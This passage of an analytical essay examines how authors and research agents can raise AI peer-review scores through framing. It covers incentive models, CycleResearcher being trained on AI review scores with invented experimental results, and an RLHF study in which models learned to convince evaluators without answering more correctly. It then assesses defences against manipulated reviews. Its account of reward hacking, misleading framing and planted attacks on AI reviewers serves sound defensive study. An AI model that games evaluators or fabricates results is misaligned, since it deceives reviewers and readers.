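As described earlier, Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026. They repeated the comparison on papers with at least two human reviews and two AI reviews. The table gives both sets of results as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the scores rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one.

| Papers included | Number of papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores combined |
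|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI review | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores predicted acceptance better in both groups, but the first row probably exaggerates the difference. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only about a fifth of all reviews were fully AI-generated, so the human average usually included more reviews and was less noisy. In the second row, which is limited to papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap falls from 0.112 to 0.047. These papers may differ in other ways, but the number of reviews seems to explain a good part of the original gap.

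Combining all the reviews gave the best predictions. This could mean that AI reviews contain information that human reviews lack, but more reviews also reduce noise, and the people making the decisions had read all of them.

Acceptance is an imperfect standard. The decision-makers could see the scores, and they may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-generated, which would lower the AUC for AI scores even if those scores were good measures of merit. The reviews also came from human reviewers who had apparently used a model to write the text but may have chosen the score themselves.

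Acceptance decisions are also unreliable. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and one rejected about half of those the other accepted, according to Hatzel and colleagues. The second committee accepted about 15% of the papers the first rejected. Baumann and colleagues report that a study of accepted NeurIPS papers found no correlation between review scores and later citations. Citations are a poor measure of merit too, but this finding is another reason not to treat human scores as the truth.

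The AUC figures support the conclusion that human scores match human committees' decisions more closely than AI scores do, though AI scores are also related to those decisions. They don't show whether a paper deserves a higher score after rewriting, because they compare different papers instead of two versions of the same paper.

### A shared reviewer that authors can consult

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors are less dangerous than those of AI reviewers because the human errors are spread across many people with different expertise. These errors partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews, and a trick that works on one reviewer may not work on another. AI models are trained in similar ways, so they are more likely to share weaknesses.

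They go too far in suggesting that no trick works on human reviewers in general. Boutron and colleagues found an effect averaged over many clinicians, and adding more clinicians wouldn't remove it. Human reviewers probably share some weaknesses for confident writing. They more likely differ from AI reviewers in degree, since human scores vary so much for other reasons.

Sharing a reviewer has advantages as well as drawbacks. Suppose a weak paper has a 20% chance of getting an undeserved acceptance from any one venue. If its authors try five venues that judge it independently, they have a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. If all five use the same AI reviewer and it always gives the same verdict on the same text, the chance stays at 20%. But if the authors find a framing that gets the paper past that reviewer, it will work at all five. Real AI reviewers fall between these two cases, because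 different models agree only partly and the gains from a framing that works on one model usually shrink when another does the reviewing.

Cheap access to AI reviewers makes such a framing much easier to find. Suppose that adding "across domains" raises scores from both human and AI reviewers by one point. If the standard deviation between human reviewers is 1.5 points, an author would need about 35 human reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or around nine submissions of each version to a conference with four reviewers per paper. If the standard deviation between AI reviews is 0.2 points, one review of each version would usually be enough.

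Authors have relied on colleagues, rejection letters and guides to academic writing to learn what human reviewers like. Learning this way is slow, and the advice is often wrong or contradictory.

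## What happens to research when authors and AI agents write for the reviewer

An author who can easily find out what raises a score still has to decide how much time to spend raising it. Economists study this kind of choice with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here the editor) rewards an agent (the author) whose work the principal can't fully observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended these models to agents who divide their attention between several tasks.

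One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but they may also spend less time on things the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. When two tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for one makes people do less of the other.

### Dividing time between experiments and framing

Suppose the authors of the sensor paper have 40 hours left before a deadline. They can spend e hours on experiments, such as testing a third dataset, and f hours on framing. Both have diminishing returns:

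- Gain in merit = 0.1√e
- Gain in score = 0.1√e + b√f

Here b is how strongly the reviewer responds to framing. Authors who only want the highest score will choose e and f so that e/f = (0.1/b)². The numbers are illustrative.

| Response to framing (b) | Hours on experiments | Hours on framing | Gain in score | Gain in merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
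| 0.20 | 8 | 32 | 1.41 | 0.28 |

In the bottom row, the first hour of framing raises the score twice as much as the first hour of experiments. The total gain in score is double that in the top row, while the gain in merit is half as large.

Most authors presumably care about the research too. If they value a point of merit as much as a point of score, then in the bottom row they spend 20 hours on experiments instead of 8.

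Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best not to reward measured performance at all. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract of the type they consider is a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would make the builder focus only on finishing on time. This assumes that builders will do some work without a bonus.

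In the sensor example, authors who ignored the score and cared only about merit would spend all their time on experiments. Twenty hours of experiments would add as much merit as 40 hours split equally between experiments and framing. An editor could therefore gain from weaker incentives even if authors worked fewer hours. But a conference that accepts a fifth of its submissions has to choose among them, so a fixed wage has no exact equivalent in peer review.

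A more serious problem with applying the model is that framing may take hardly any time. Li and colleagues needed about five minutes to optimise an abstract, which wouldn't stop anyone from running another experiment. Quick framing could still reduce experimental work if authors only want to reach a threshold. Suppose the sensor paper needs another 0.6 points, which would take 36 hours of experiments. If an automated rewrite provides 0.45 points, the average gain that Baumann and colleagues measured, the remaining 0.15 would take just over two hours.

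If every author used the rewrite and the editor raised the threshold by 0.45 points, authors would be back to 36 hours of effort. Effort would therefore fall most while only some authors used the rewrite, or before the editor raised the threshold.

None of the experiments on revised papers measured how authors divide their time between framing and experiments. The nearest evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal whose submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports the journal's finding that business schools that had responded strongly to a publication ranking also changed their behaviour most. Their additional submissions were concentrated among papers with noticeable AI writing. This fits the multitask model, since papers are easier to count than to judge, but it is evidence about quantity and quality rather than framing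 and experiments.

### Anticipating what authors will do

The multitask model concerns how authors spend their effort, while *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines how an evaluator can make accurate decisions when people will change what the evaluator sees. It describes a game in which Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applications, and Contestant can then alter the application at a cost. For example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If schools used this number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

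Formally, a Contestant whose true features are x presents the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth two units more than rejection, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than two units. Jury wants the decision that would have been right for x.

If Jury knows how much effort framing takes, it can allow for it. Suppose each extra point of score takes two units of effort, so authors will add at most about one point. An editor who wants papers that would score at least 6 without added framing can set the threshold at 7. Authors of papers scoring between 6 and 7 will improve the framing and be accepted, while authors of weaker papers won't find it worthwhile. The editor accepts the right papers, but some good papers need extra work on framing that adds nothing to the research.

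This fails if exaggerating is harder for some authors than for others. An author who can add two points with the same effort will get a 5 accepted, while one who refuses to exaggerate will have a 6.5 rejected. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for some cost functions, which specify how hard it is to exaggerate, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. In peer review, that difficulty probably depends on an author's scruples, which an editor can't observe.

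Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models contestants who have to estimate an unpublished rule from the data they have. Authors may find it fairly easy to estimate an AI reviewer's rule, since they can practise on a similar public model.

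### When a score can still reward real work

Hardt and colleagues' model has no place for changes that the evaluator would welcome, such as a new experiment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish between effort that improves the work and effort that improves only its measured features. If x_j is the effort spent on action j, the value of feature i is

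F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j),

where α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and has to choose a scoring rule that makes the desired effort worthwhile.

Whether such a rule exists depends on whether other actions can raise the features as much as the desired one with less effort. Let κ be the smallest total effort, over all combinations of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired effort. κ is at most 1, because one unit of the desired effort meets this condition. If κ is less than 1, no rule that rewards higher features will get people to put in any of the desired effort. If κ equals 1, scoring people by some weighted sum of the features will get them to put in only the desired effort.

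Suppose a reviewer scores soundness and contribution, and an hour of experiments adds two points to each score. An hour spent rewording the methods adds three points to soundness only, and an hour spent rewording the introduction adds three to contribution only. Rewording raises either score faster, but matching the gain from an hour of experiments would take 40 minutes of each kind of rewording, or 80 minutes in total. With equal weights and constant returns, authors therefore do best by running experiments. If the editor counted only soundness, they would do best by rewording the methods.

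Now suppose that one edit raises both criteria by three units an hour. Forty minutes of editing can then replace an hour of experiments, and no choice of weights will make the experiments more worthwhile. Current AI reviewers seem closer to this case, because Li and colleagues' rewritten abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution together. If so, changing the weights would do little to encourage experiments. In theory, adding a criterion that only experiments could satisfy would restore the incentive.

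The theorem assumes that authors respond optimally and that the editor knows how much each action contributes. In practice, it is probably useful for choosing what to measure rather than for calculating exact weights.

### What editors have seen in real submissions

Editors at *Organization Science* used Pangram to measure AI writing in 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Cohen reports that, after ChatGPT's release, 11.9% of papers with AI scores of 15% or less received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with 3.2% of papers with scores of 70% or more.

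Papers with more AI writing were harder to read and contained more jargon, but they were also more specific and hedged less. Less hedging therefore didn't obviously help authors at this journal. The comparison doesn't show whether editors disliked the writing or the research. Much of the AI text also probably came from older models with a more recognisable style.

These results are broadly consistent with Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence that writing has become a less reliable sign of quality. But in both studies, authors were mostly writing for human readers, so neither shows what happens when authors write to get a high score from an AI.

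Editors at *Organization Science* also seem to have got little from AI-written reviews. Their decisions correlated with human reviews but not with reviews written with heavy AI use. At ICLR, however, the scores attached to AI-generated reviews predicted acceptance to some extent. The difference may be due to the measures used, the field or the way editors use reviews.

### What experiments predict for a whole field

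#### Careful authors

If AI scores influenced decisions more, authors who kept accurate hedges could lose out to authors who dropped them. The experiment described earlier, in which cautious wording lowered AI scores by 0.35 points on average, is decent evidence for this incentive to drop hedges. It isn't evidence that careful authors have lost places at real venues, and the results from *Organization Science*, a journal run by human editors, don't suggest that this has happened there.

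Baumann and colleagues' rewrites showed that a paper can score higher even with added hedging words. The important thing is that authors accurately say where their evidence is weak. If they stop, people who use the published paper lose this information too, which is arguably worse than a misleading review score.

#### Similar papers

Baumann and colleagues predict that widespread rewriting for AI reviewers will produce an "intellectual monoculture". They converted the abstracts and introductions of papers into numerical representations of their language and meaning, then compared each pair. Average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting, where 1 is the maximum.

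They call this a large effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.02. Their test statistic of 84.8 is almost exactly d times the square root of the number of pairs, which implies that d is the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the rises across pairs. If the changes were normally distributed, about 85% of pairs became more similar. The effect was therefore consistent across pairs, but the papers remained far from identical.

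The paper reports 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs, and it would take 118 to make 6,903. The rewriting models also came from one company, so some convergence in style is unsurprising, and authors using a wider range of models might converge less. Similar introductions also don't show that researchers have started choosing similar questions or methods.

AI feedback could also make the content of papers more similar. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers. Authors who add a passage to answer each generic question may end up with the same passages. In the actual ICLR reviews, the difference in similarity was much smaller, at 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. A field-wide monoculture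 is therefore plausible, but nobody has observed one yet.

#### Unequal resources

Authors with more computing power can try more versions of a paper, but the direct evidence that this gives them a large advantage comes from a test in which Li and colleagues used a larger budget on a single paper.

Picking the best of many drafts has diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 drafts is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Producing ten times as many drafts therefore increases the gain by less than a third. A cleverer search could do better. On the other hand, cheap feedback from AI reviewers could help researchers who have few colleagues to read their drafts.

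### Research agents that learn from review scores

A research agent can produce many more drafts than a person. Developers can have it write several and keep the one that an AI reviewer scores highest, which leaves the agent unchanged. They can also use the score as a training reward, which makes the agent more likely to write papers that score well.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained two models. CycleReviewer learned to review from the human reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers, and CycleResearcher learned to write papers from 12,696 accepted machine-learning papers. CycleResearcher then wrote three drafts for each of a large set of reference lists, and CycleReviewer scored them. The researchers trained CycleResearcher to make the highest-scoring draft of each three more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, then repeated the process with new drafts.

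To speed this up, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results, as they state prominently. The reward could therefore depend only on the text, including the research idea, the proposed design and the made-up results, and not on whether an experiment had worked.

They compared CycleResearcher with the AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The AI Scientist prompts commercial models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers, and it has its own AI reviewer. The table shows average scores on a 10-point scale.

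| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers by people | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Preprints by people | 5.24 | Not tested |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | Not tested |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer scored the best-of-100 papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while human experts scored them 1.6 points below. We would expect this if selection partly exploited the AI reviewer's errors. However, only three experts took part, they read ten papers from each AI system, and the human scores for accepted papers came from ICLR's reviewers instead. The experts also didn't score any unselected drafts, so we can't tell whether picking the best of 100 raised their scores, lowered them or made no difference.

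Choosing the best of 100 drafts raised CycleResearcher's AI score much more than reinforcement learning did. The average was 5.12 without reinforcement learning, which added 0.24 points, and selection added another 1.66. Like some of Li and colleagues' rewrites, selection also made the simulated reviewers agree more, and the gap between the harshest and most generous scores fell from 3.2 points to 2.0.

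CycleResearcher's papers, which report invented results, scored higher than the AI Scientist's with both the AI reviewer and the human experts, even though the AI Scientist is designed to run its experiments. The higher scores don't mean the science is better, because reviewers who see only the text, whether human or AI, can't give much credit for having done the work.

More recent systems use similar methods. Yang and colleagues' 2026 system for revising papers, described earlier, keeps a new version only if the AI reviews are more favourable. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives CycleResearcher as its example of training a model to write papers with generated reviews as the reward. Newer work in the survey, such as ReviewRL, uses reinforcement learning to improve the reviews.

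### Misleading framing without intent

Training can produce misleading framing even if nobody wants it. Suppose some of an agent's drafts say that a method works "across domains", and this phrase raises their scores by 0.5 points on average. Suppose also that scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is roughly what CycleResearcher's gain from 100 drafts implies. A draft with the phrase will then score higher than a draft without it about 70% of the time.

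If a phrase is common in the winning drafts, training makes the agent use it more often in the next round. This happens whether the paper has two datasets or twelve, unless the reviewer credits the phrase only when the evidence supports it. The agent doesn't need a concept of a reviewer or an intention to deceive one. The developer may see only that the average score has gone up, which was the purpose of the training.

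A human author might avoid exaggerating out of honesty or concern for their reputation, which the strategic-classification model would count as costs. A training process includes such costs only if the developer adds them. Without them, optimising harder can make things worse, as happened in the reward-model experiments described earlier.

CycleReviewer evidently penalised obviously bad writing. When Weng and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that kept CycleResearcher close to its preferred drafts, the model began to produce repetitive text and serious errors, and its average score fell to 4.91. Plausible overstatement is harder to catch, and the published scores don't show how much of CycleResearcher's improvement came from better research plans and how much from better framing.

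Similar training has misled human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. They tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing people their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

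That study comes close to demonstrating the mechanism directly, because it measured correctness separately from approval. But its models are now old, its evaluators were short of time, and none of its tasks involved writing a research paper.

More recent evidence from research agents is somewhat reassuring. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two papers that agents wrote on questions human researchers had also studied. It found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion, although seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected them to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. Presentation was a weakness. One agent's paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version.

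Two papers are too few to rule out a problem that might appear in one paper in ten. Some of the study's collaborators also thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to gaming the evaluation, though it fell outside the study's definition. The result is weak evidence about agents trained specifically to raise a review score, where the risk should be greatest.

Training new AI reviewers on papers written to please the old ones could have longer-term effects. If the training data also included careful human judgements, the effect might be helpful, because a new reviewer could learn that confident framing no longer indicates merit. If the judgements came from the old AI reviewers, the new one would probably learn their mistakes. Wang and colleagues found much weaker evidence for such long-term feedback than for people's ability to manipulate AI reviews, and caution that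 reusing papers and reviews doesn't by itself demonstrate a closed loop.

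## Designing evaluators that judge the evidence

To resist misleading framing, an AI reviewer could score an extract of the evidence, judge soundness before it reads the rest of the paper, average its scores over reworded versions of the paper, learn from matched examples, check the paper against outside records, or give framing less weight. Researchers have tested parts of these designs, mostly on chatbot answers. Nobody appears to have tested a complete design on papers that authors had revised to beat it.

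### Scoring an extract of the evidence

The most direct approach is to keep the paper away from the model that scores it. One program, the extractor, copies the claims, methods and results into a fixed form, and a second program scores the form. If E(x) is the form for paper x and g is the scoring rule, the score is

S(x) = g(E(x)).

If two versions of a paper produce the same form, they get the same score, apart from any randomness in the scoring model. A persuasive introduction can affect the score only by changing the form. The table shows what an extractor might record for two versions of the sensor paper.

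| Field | Plain version | Grand version |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | Five, one of them new | Five, one of them new |
| Datasets | Air quality, household electricity | Air quality, household electricity |
| Error, best existing method and new method | 10.0 and 9.7; 8.0 and 7.8 | 10.0 and 9.7; 8.0 and 7.8 |
| Main claim | A small adjustment helps a little | A new approach works across domains |
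| Stated limitations | Only two datasets | None |

If the form has only the first three rows, both versions get the same score. Adding the last two rows lets framing affect the score. An editor could leave them out, but then the reviewer couldn't penalise exaggeration. It would probably be better to include the main claim only so that the reviewer can check it against the results. An unsupported claim could then lower the score, but no claim could raise it by itself.

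The weak point is now the extractor, which still has to read the whole paper. It may fill in a field for the breadth of the evaluation with "across domains". A field for the names of the datasets leaves less room for error.

Yang and colleagues' blind comparison of original and revised papers gives some idea of which extracted fields to trust. On a scale where 2 means unchanged, the methods scored 1.87, so they had hardly changed. The reported results averaged only 1.60, although the revising system had instructions to leave every number alone. An extractor should therefore copy results from the tables instead of summarising the authors' description of them.

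*Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) uses a form of this kind. For each claim, a language model records the exact wording, where it appears, the evidence for it and whether the conclusion is justified. The model doesn't take claims from the abstract, which should make rewriting the abstract less useful. But it also rates the evidence as strong, moderate or weak, and confident framing could sway that judgement. Wang and colleagues describe newer review systems that keep similar records of claims, evidence and risks, so people can inspect the steps behind a verdict.

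The best evidence that a fixed list of questions improves reviewing comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They used a language model to split past reviews into separate criticisms, kept those that a reader could settle from the paper itself, and grouped them into checklist items. Very broad items apply to almost any paper and very narrow ones rarely recur, so they chose the level of detail that gave the largest difference between the overlap among reviewers of the same paper and the overlap among reviewers of different papers. For NeurIPS 2021, the best checklist had 100 items, with an overlap of 16.2% for the same paper and 6.1% for different papers.

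The checklist reduced the mean squared error of a three-reviewer panel by 58% for NeurIPS 2021 and 21% for ICLR 2022 in simulations with AI reviewers on 30 papers from each conference. In a study with 20 people, the error in a ranking of NeurIPS papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22.

These results concern disagreement between reviewers, not framing. For a panel's score, Liu and colleagues define the error as the distance from the average score that all eligible reviewers would give without the checklist. It has two parts:

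Mean squared error = variance between panels + (shift in the average score)².

A checklist helps if it reduces the variance by more than the error it adds by shifting the average. But if reviewers without a checklist overrate confident papers, a checklist that corrected this would also shift the average, and so would count as less accurate. An editor worried about framing would need to measure accuracy against something else, such as the judgement of experts who had checked the claims.

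A form also leaves out merits that may not fit any of its fields, such as an original question or an elegant proof. Authors who know the fields can tailor their papers to them.

### Scoring soundness before the writing

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring a paper's soundness from its methods, experiments and results, before and independently of judging the writing. They did not test this recommendation.

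Changing the order of the questions isn't enough if the model has already read the whole paper. Conference forms already have separate scores for soundness and presentation, yet rewritten abstracts raised the soundness scores more than the presentation scores. A stronger safeguard would withhold the abstract, introduction and conclusion until the system had recorded a soundness score that later stages couldn't change. A fixed rule would also have to combine the recorded scores, because the framing could still influence a model that chose the overall rating freely.

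For the sensor paper, the evaluator would read about the five methods, the two datasets and the errors in the first stage, and might give 2 out of 4 for soundness. In the second stage, it would read the introduction and could reward clear writing, but the phrase "across domains" could no longer raise the soundness score.

Withholding sections wouldn't remove all the framing. In the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6, the authors' new description of the two datasets as "complementary data regimes" appeared in the experimental section, which any judge of soundness has to read. The first stage could also miss a relevant detail that appears only in the introduction. Authors could fix this by moving the detail to the methods section, where it probably belongs.

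*Beyond Imitation* partly tests working in stages. Its reviewer builds a detailed understanding of a manuscript before writing the review, but it still frequently failed when the researchers explicitly tried to manipulate it. Explicit manipulation is different from reframing, so this is weak evidence about Yang and colleagues' proposal, but it suggests that careful reading before judging isn't enough protection by itself.

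### Averaging over neutral rewrites

A venue could have a language model rewrite each submission several times in plain language, score every rewrite and take the average. With k rewrites r₁(x), …, r_k(x) of paper x, and f as the AI reviewer's score, the result is

S̄(x) = (1/k) Σ f(r_i(x)).

Suppose that a score is the sum of m, which depends on the evidence, φ, which depends on the framing, w, which depends on the exact wording, and random noise e. Each rewrite has new wording and new noise but keeps the evidence and the framing, so

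S̄(x) = m + φ + (1/k) Σ (w_i + e_i).

As k increases, the last term approaches a constant that reflects the rewriting model's usual style. If that style affects every paper equally, wording no longer influences the ranking. But φ is the same in every rewrite, so averaging does not change it.

Suppose the claim "across domains" adds 1.0 point to the sensor paper's score and a lucky choice of words adds 0.3. Averaging the scores of several rewritten versions removes the 0.3 but keeps the 1.0, because a rewriter instructed to preserve the meaning has to keep the claim. Instructions to remove unsupported claims would require the rewriter to judge what the evidence supports, which AI reviewers often do badly.

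Averaging would still make scores more stable. If differences in wording produce a standard deviation of 0.3 points and noise produces 0.2, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.36, while the average of nine independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.12. Authors would therefore gain less from submitting whichever draft happened to score best.

The closest test used a single rewrite of each chatbot answer. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), researchers changed the style of answers to raise their scores from AI judges, then had another model strip out stylistic elements before the judges scored them. The table shows average scores, from 1 to 9, for two sets of test questions.

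| Questions | Answers | No defence | Style removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Original | 6.35 | 6.29 |
| AlpacaEval | Altered | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| Arena-Hard | Original | 6.09 | 5.45 |
| Arena-Hard | Altered | 8.50 | 5.51 |

The defence removed most of the advantage on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it on Arena-Hard. It also lowered the scores of the original Arena-Hard answers by 0.64 points, which would matter less if every answer went through the same process.

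Research papers are probably harder to protect this way. A model can remove formatting from an answer without changing its meaning, but a paper's score seems to depend more on framing than on wording. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, presenting a paper's scope more broadly raised its score by 0.14 points on average, and presenting it more narrowly lowered it by 0.29. The sensor paper's "across domains" is also a statement about scope, though the rewriters in the experiment had instructions to stay within what the evidence supported.

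A neutral style also doesn't help a judge that can't follow the argument. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student answers to maths problems that an AI judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them.

### Training on matched and flawed versions

Developers could instead train the reviewer to ignore presentation. *reWordBench* (2025) does this for reward models. Adapted to papers, its method would minimise

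(f(x) − s)² + α(f(x) − f(x′))²,

where s is the correct score, x′ is a paraphrase of x, and α sets the penalty for scoring the two versions differently. If the plain sensor paper scores 5 and a reworded version scores 6, the second term adds α to the loss. The researchers trained only on paraphrases, but the models also became more robust to other changes. A higher α gave more robustness.

A reviewer could give matched versions equal scores by paying little attention to the text, so it also needs examples that deserve different scores. Let x⁻ be a version of the sensor paper in which the researchers tuned their methods on the same readings they used for testing. Developers could add the term

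β max(0, d − f(x) + f(x⁻)),

which penalises the reviewer unless the flawed version scores at least d points lower. With d = 1 and scores of 5.0 and 4.8, the penalty is 0.8β.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines similar ideas to train a model that scores chatbot answers. In some training pairs, the answers differ mainly in one real quality, and the researchers label the better one. Other pairs teach the model what to ignore. For example, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it, so the model learns not to reward bullet points unless the content is relevant.

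None of these studies trained a reviewer of research papers, but the faulty and harmless versions of papers that Dycke and Gurevych produced would be suitable for training one.

A revised paper should count as a tie with the original only if it is a fair rewording. Labelling all of Yang and colleagues' revised papers as ties would teach the reviewer to ignore some real changes, including exaggerated conclusions.

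Authors may also find framings that the training data didn't cover. Wang and colleagues describe SafeReview, a system that trains a reviewer against progressively stronger attacks. It preserved the ranking of papers better than training against a fixed set of attacks did. But SafeReview responds to work on explicit attacks, such as instructions planted in the text. Ordinary reframing is harder to defend against because the same sentence can be fair in one paper and misleading in another.

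### Checking code, data and earlier work

The designs so far rely mostly on what the authors wrote. A reviewer could also run the code, inspect the data and search for earlier research, none of which changes when the authors rewrite the introduction.

The strongest evidence for this is a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, in which access to code, logs and execution traces raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82% and exposed errors that were hard to find in the paper alone. On a 2025 benchmark of 91 confirmed errors in published papers, no model found more than 21.1% of them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and newer models would probably do better on the benchmark.

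For the sensor paper, a reviewer could run the code to confirm that the average error falls from 10.0 to 9.7. It could check whether tuning and testing used separate readings, even if the paper doesn't say. It could also see from the data folder that there are two datasets, whatever the introduction said about domains, though it would still have to decide whether two are enough.

Claims about novelty need a search of the literature. *PRISM* (2026) has a procedure for checking what reviewers say about novelty, which a venue could adapt to check what authors say:

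1. A language model extracts the paper's main task, up to three contributions and some key terms.
2. An ordinary program turns the task and contributions into queries and searches a database of papers.
3. A language model compares each novelty claim with each relevant paper it finds, and a claim that it can't verify gets no credit.

If the sensor paper claimed to be the first to make its adjustment, the search might find an earlier paper that did the same thing. But the queries come from the authors' description of their work, so giving a familiar method a new name could steer the search away from the closest earlier work, even unintentionally. Searching from the equations or code as well might help, but that is only a suggestion.

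Reviewers can't rerun every experiment, because some authors can't share medical or commercial data, some experiments cost too much to repeat, and many papers have no code. Reviewers need a rule for papers without code that doesn't reward authors for withholding it. Code that runs successfully also doesn't show whether the authors left out unfavourable runs. Full logs could help, but authors or their research agents may select or invent those too.

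Despite these problems, checking outside evidence looks like the most promising of the six designs. It gives the reviewer new information about merit, while most of the others only limit the influence of misleading information.

### Giving framing less weight

A simpler option is to keep the information that authors can manipulate but rely on it less. In Frankel and Kartik's model (*Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, 2022), people differ in how easily they can inflate a measure, and they inflate it more when the decision depends on it more. The decision-maker does best by committing in advance to rely on the measure less than its apparent accuracy would justify.

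A simple version shows why. Let q be a paper's quality, with variance 1, and let β be the weight the editor gives to a signal x. Authors inflate the signal in proportion to that weight, so x = q + βg, where g is an author's ability to inflate it and is unrelated to quality. If the editor estimates quality as βx plus a suitable constant, the mean squared error is

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴,

where k is the variance of g. Take k = 1. Full weight gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the signal.

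An editor who takes the current amount of inflation as given, and keeps adjusting to it, ends up with a weight β that satisfies β + β³ = 1, so β is about 0.68 and the error is 0.32. An editor who allows for the authors' response chooses β + 2β³ = 1, which lowers the weight to about 0.59 and the error to 0.29. Authors then inflate the signal less, so its correlation with quality rises from 0.83 to 0.86.

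The editor has to keep this commitment. Once authors have submitted papers expecting a weight of 0.59, the most accurate weight for those papers is 0.74, so the editor will be tempted to raise it. If authors expect that, they will inflate more again.

The same idea works in the earlier numerical model of merit and framing. The table shows the correlation between score and merit for different weights on framing, F, with everything else unchanged.

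| Weight on framing | Natural framing | Unequal optimisation (standard deviation 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the correlation by 0.04 if authors write naturally and raises it by about 0.21 if they optimise unequally. An editor who wants the highest correlation on average should therefore make the cut if the chance of unequal optimisation is more than about 16%. Among the top-scoring fifth of papers, the cut would lower average merit from 1.09 to 1.04 if authors write naturally and raise it from 0.68 to 0.97 if they optimise unequally.

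These figures probably understate the benefit, because they are calculated as if authors would optimise just as hard when framing counts for less. But the weights are illustrative, and nobody knows how much real AI reviewers rely on framing.

Developers cannot directly adjust how much framing affects a language model's scores, but they could estimate how much simple features of style contribute and subtract that amount. *Turning Bias into Bugs* tested this on chatbot answers, and it barely worked. On AlpacaEval, the advantage of the altered answers stayed at 2.19 points after a linear correction and fell only to 2.16 after a more flexible one based on 18 features. The judges were evidently responding mostly to things other than features a program can count, such as length and headings.

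Editors would have more control if they scored the evidence and the presentation separately. They could then give the presentation score a small, published weight. This still depends on keeping framing out of the evidence score, so reweighting can only supplement the other designs.

### The limits of strictness, secrecy and extra reviewers

Venues may prefer easier measures, such as telling the AI reviewer to be strict, hiding its instructions or running several models. Each can help a little, but none makes the reviewer better at judging whether the evidence supports a claim.

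Strict instructions mostly lower all scores together. Li, Wang and colleagues found an average drop of 1.36 points. If every score fell by that much, a plain version of a paper at 5 and a grand version at 6 would fall to 3.64 and 4.64, leaving the gap unchanged. An editor who still wanted to accept a fifth of the papers would have to lower the threshold. In their experiment, the average gap between favourable and unfavourable rewrites was slightly larger under strict instructions, at 0.34 points compared with 0.27, though the direction of the change varied.

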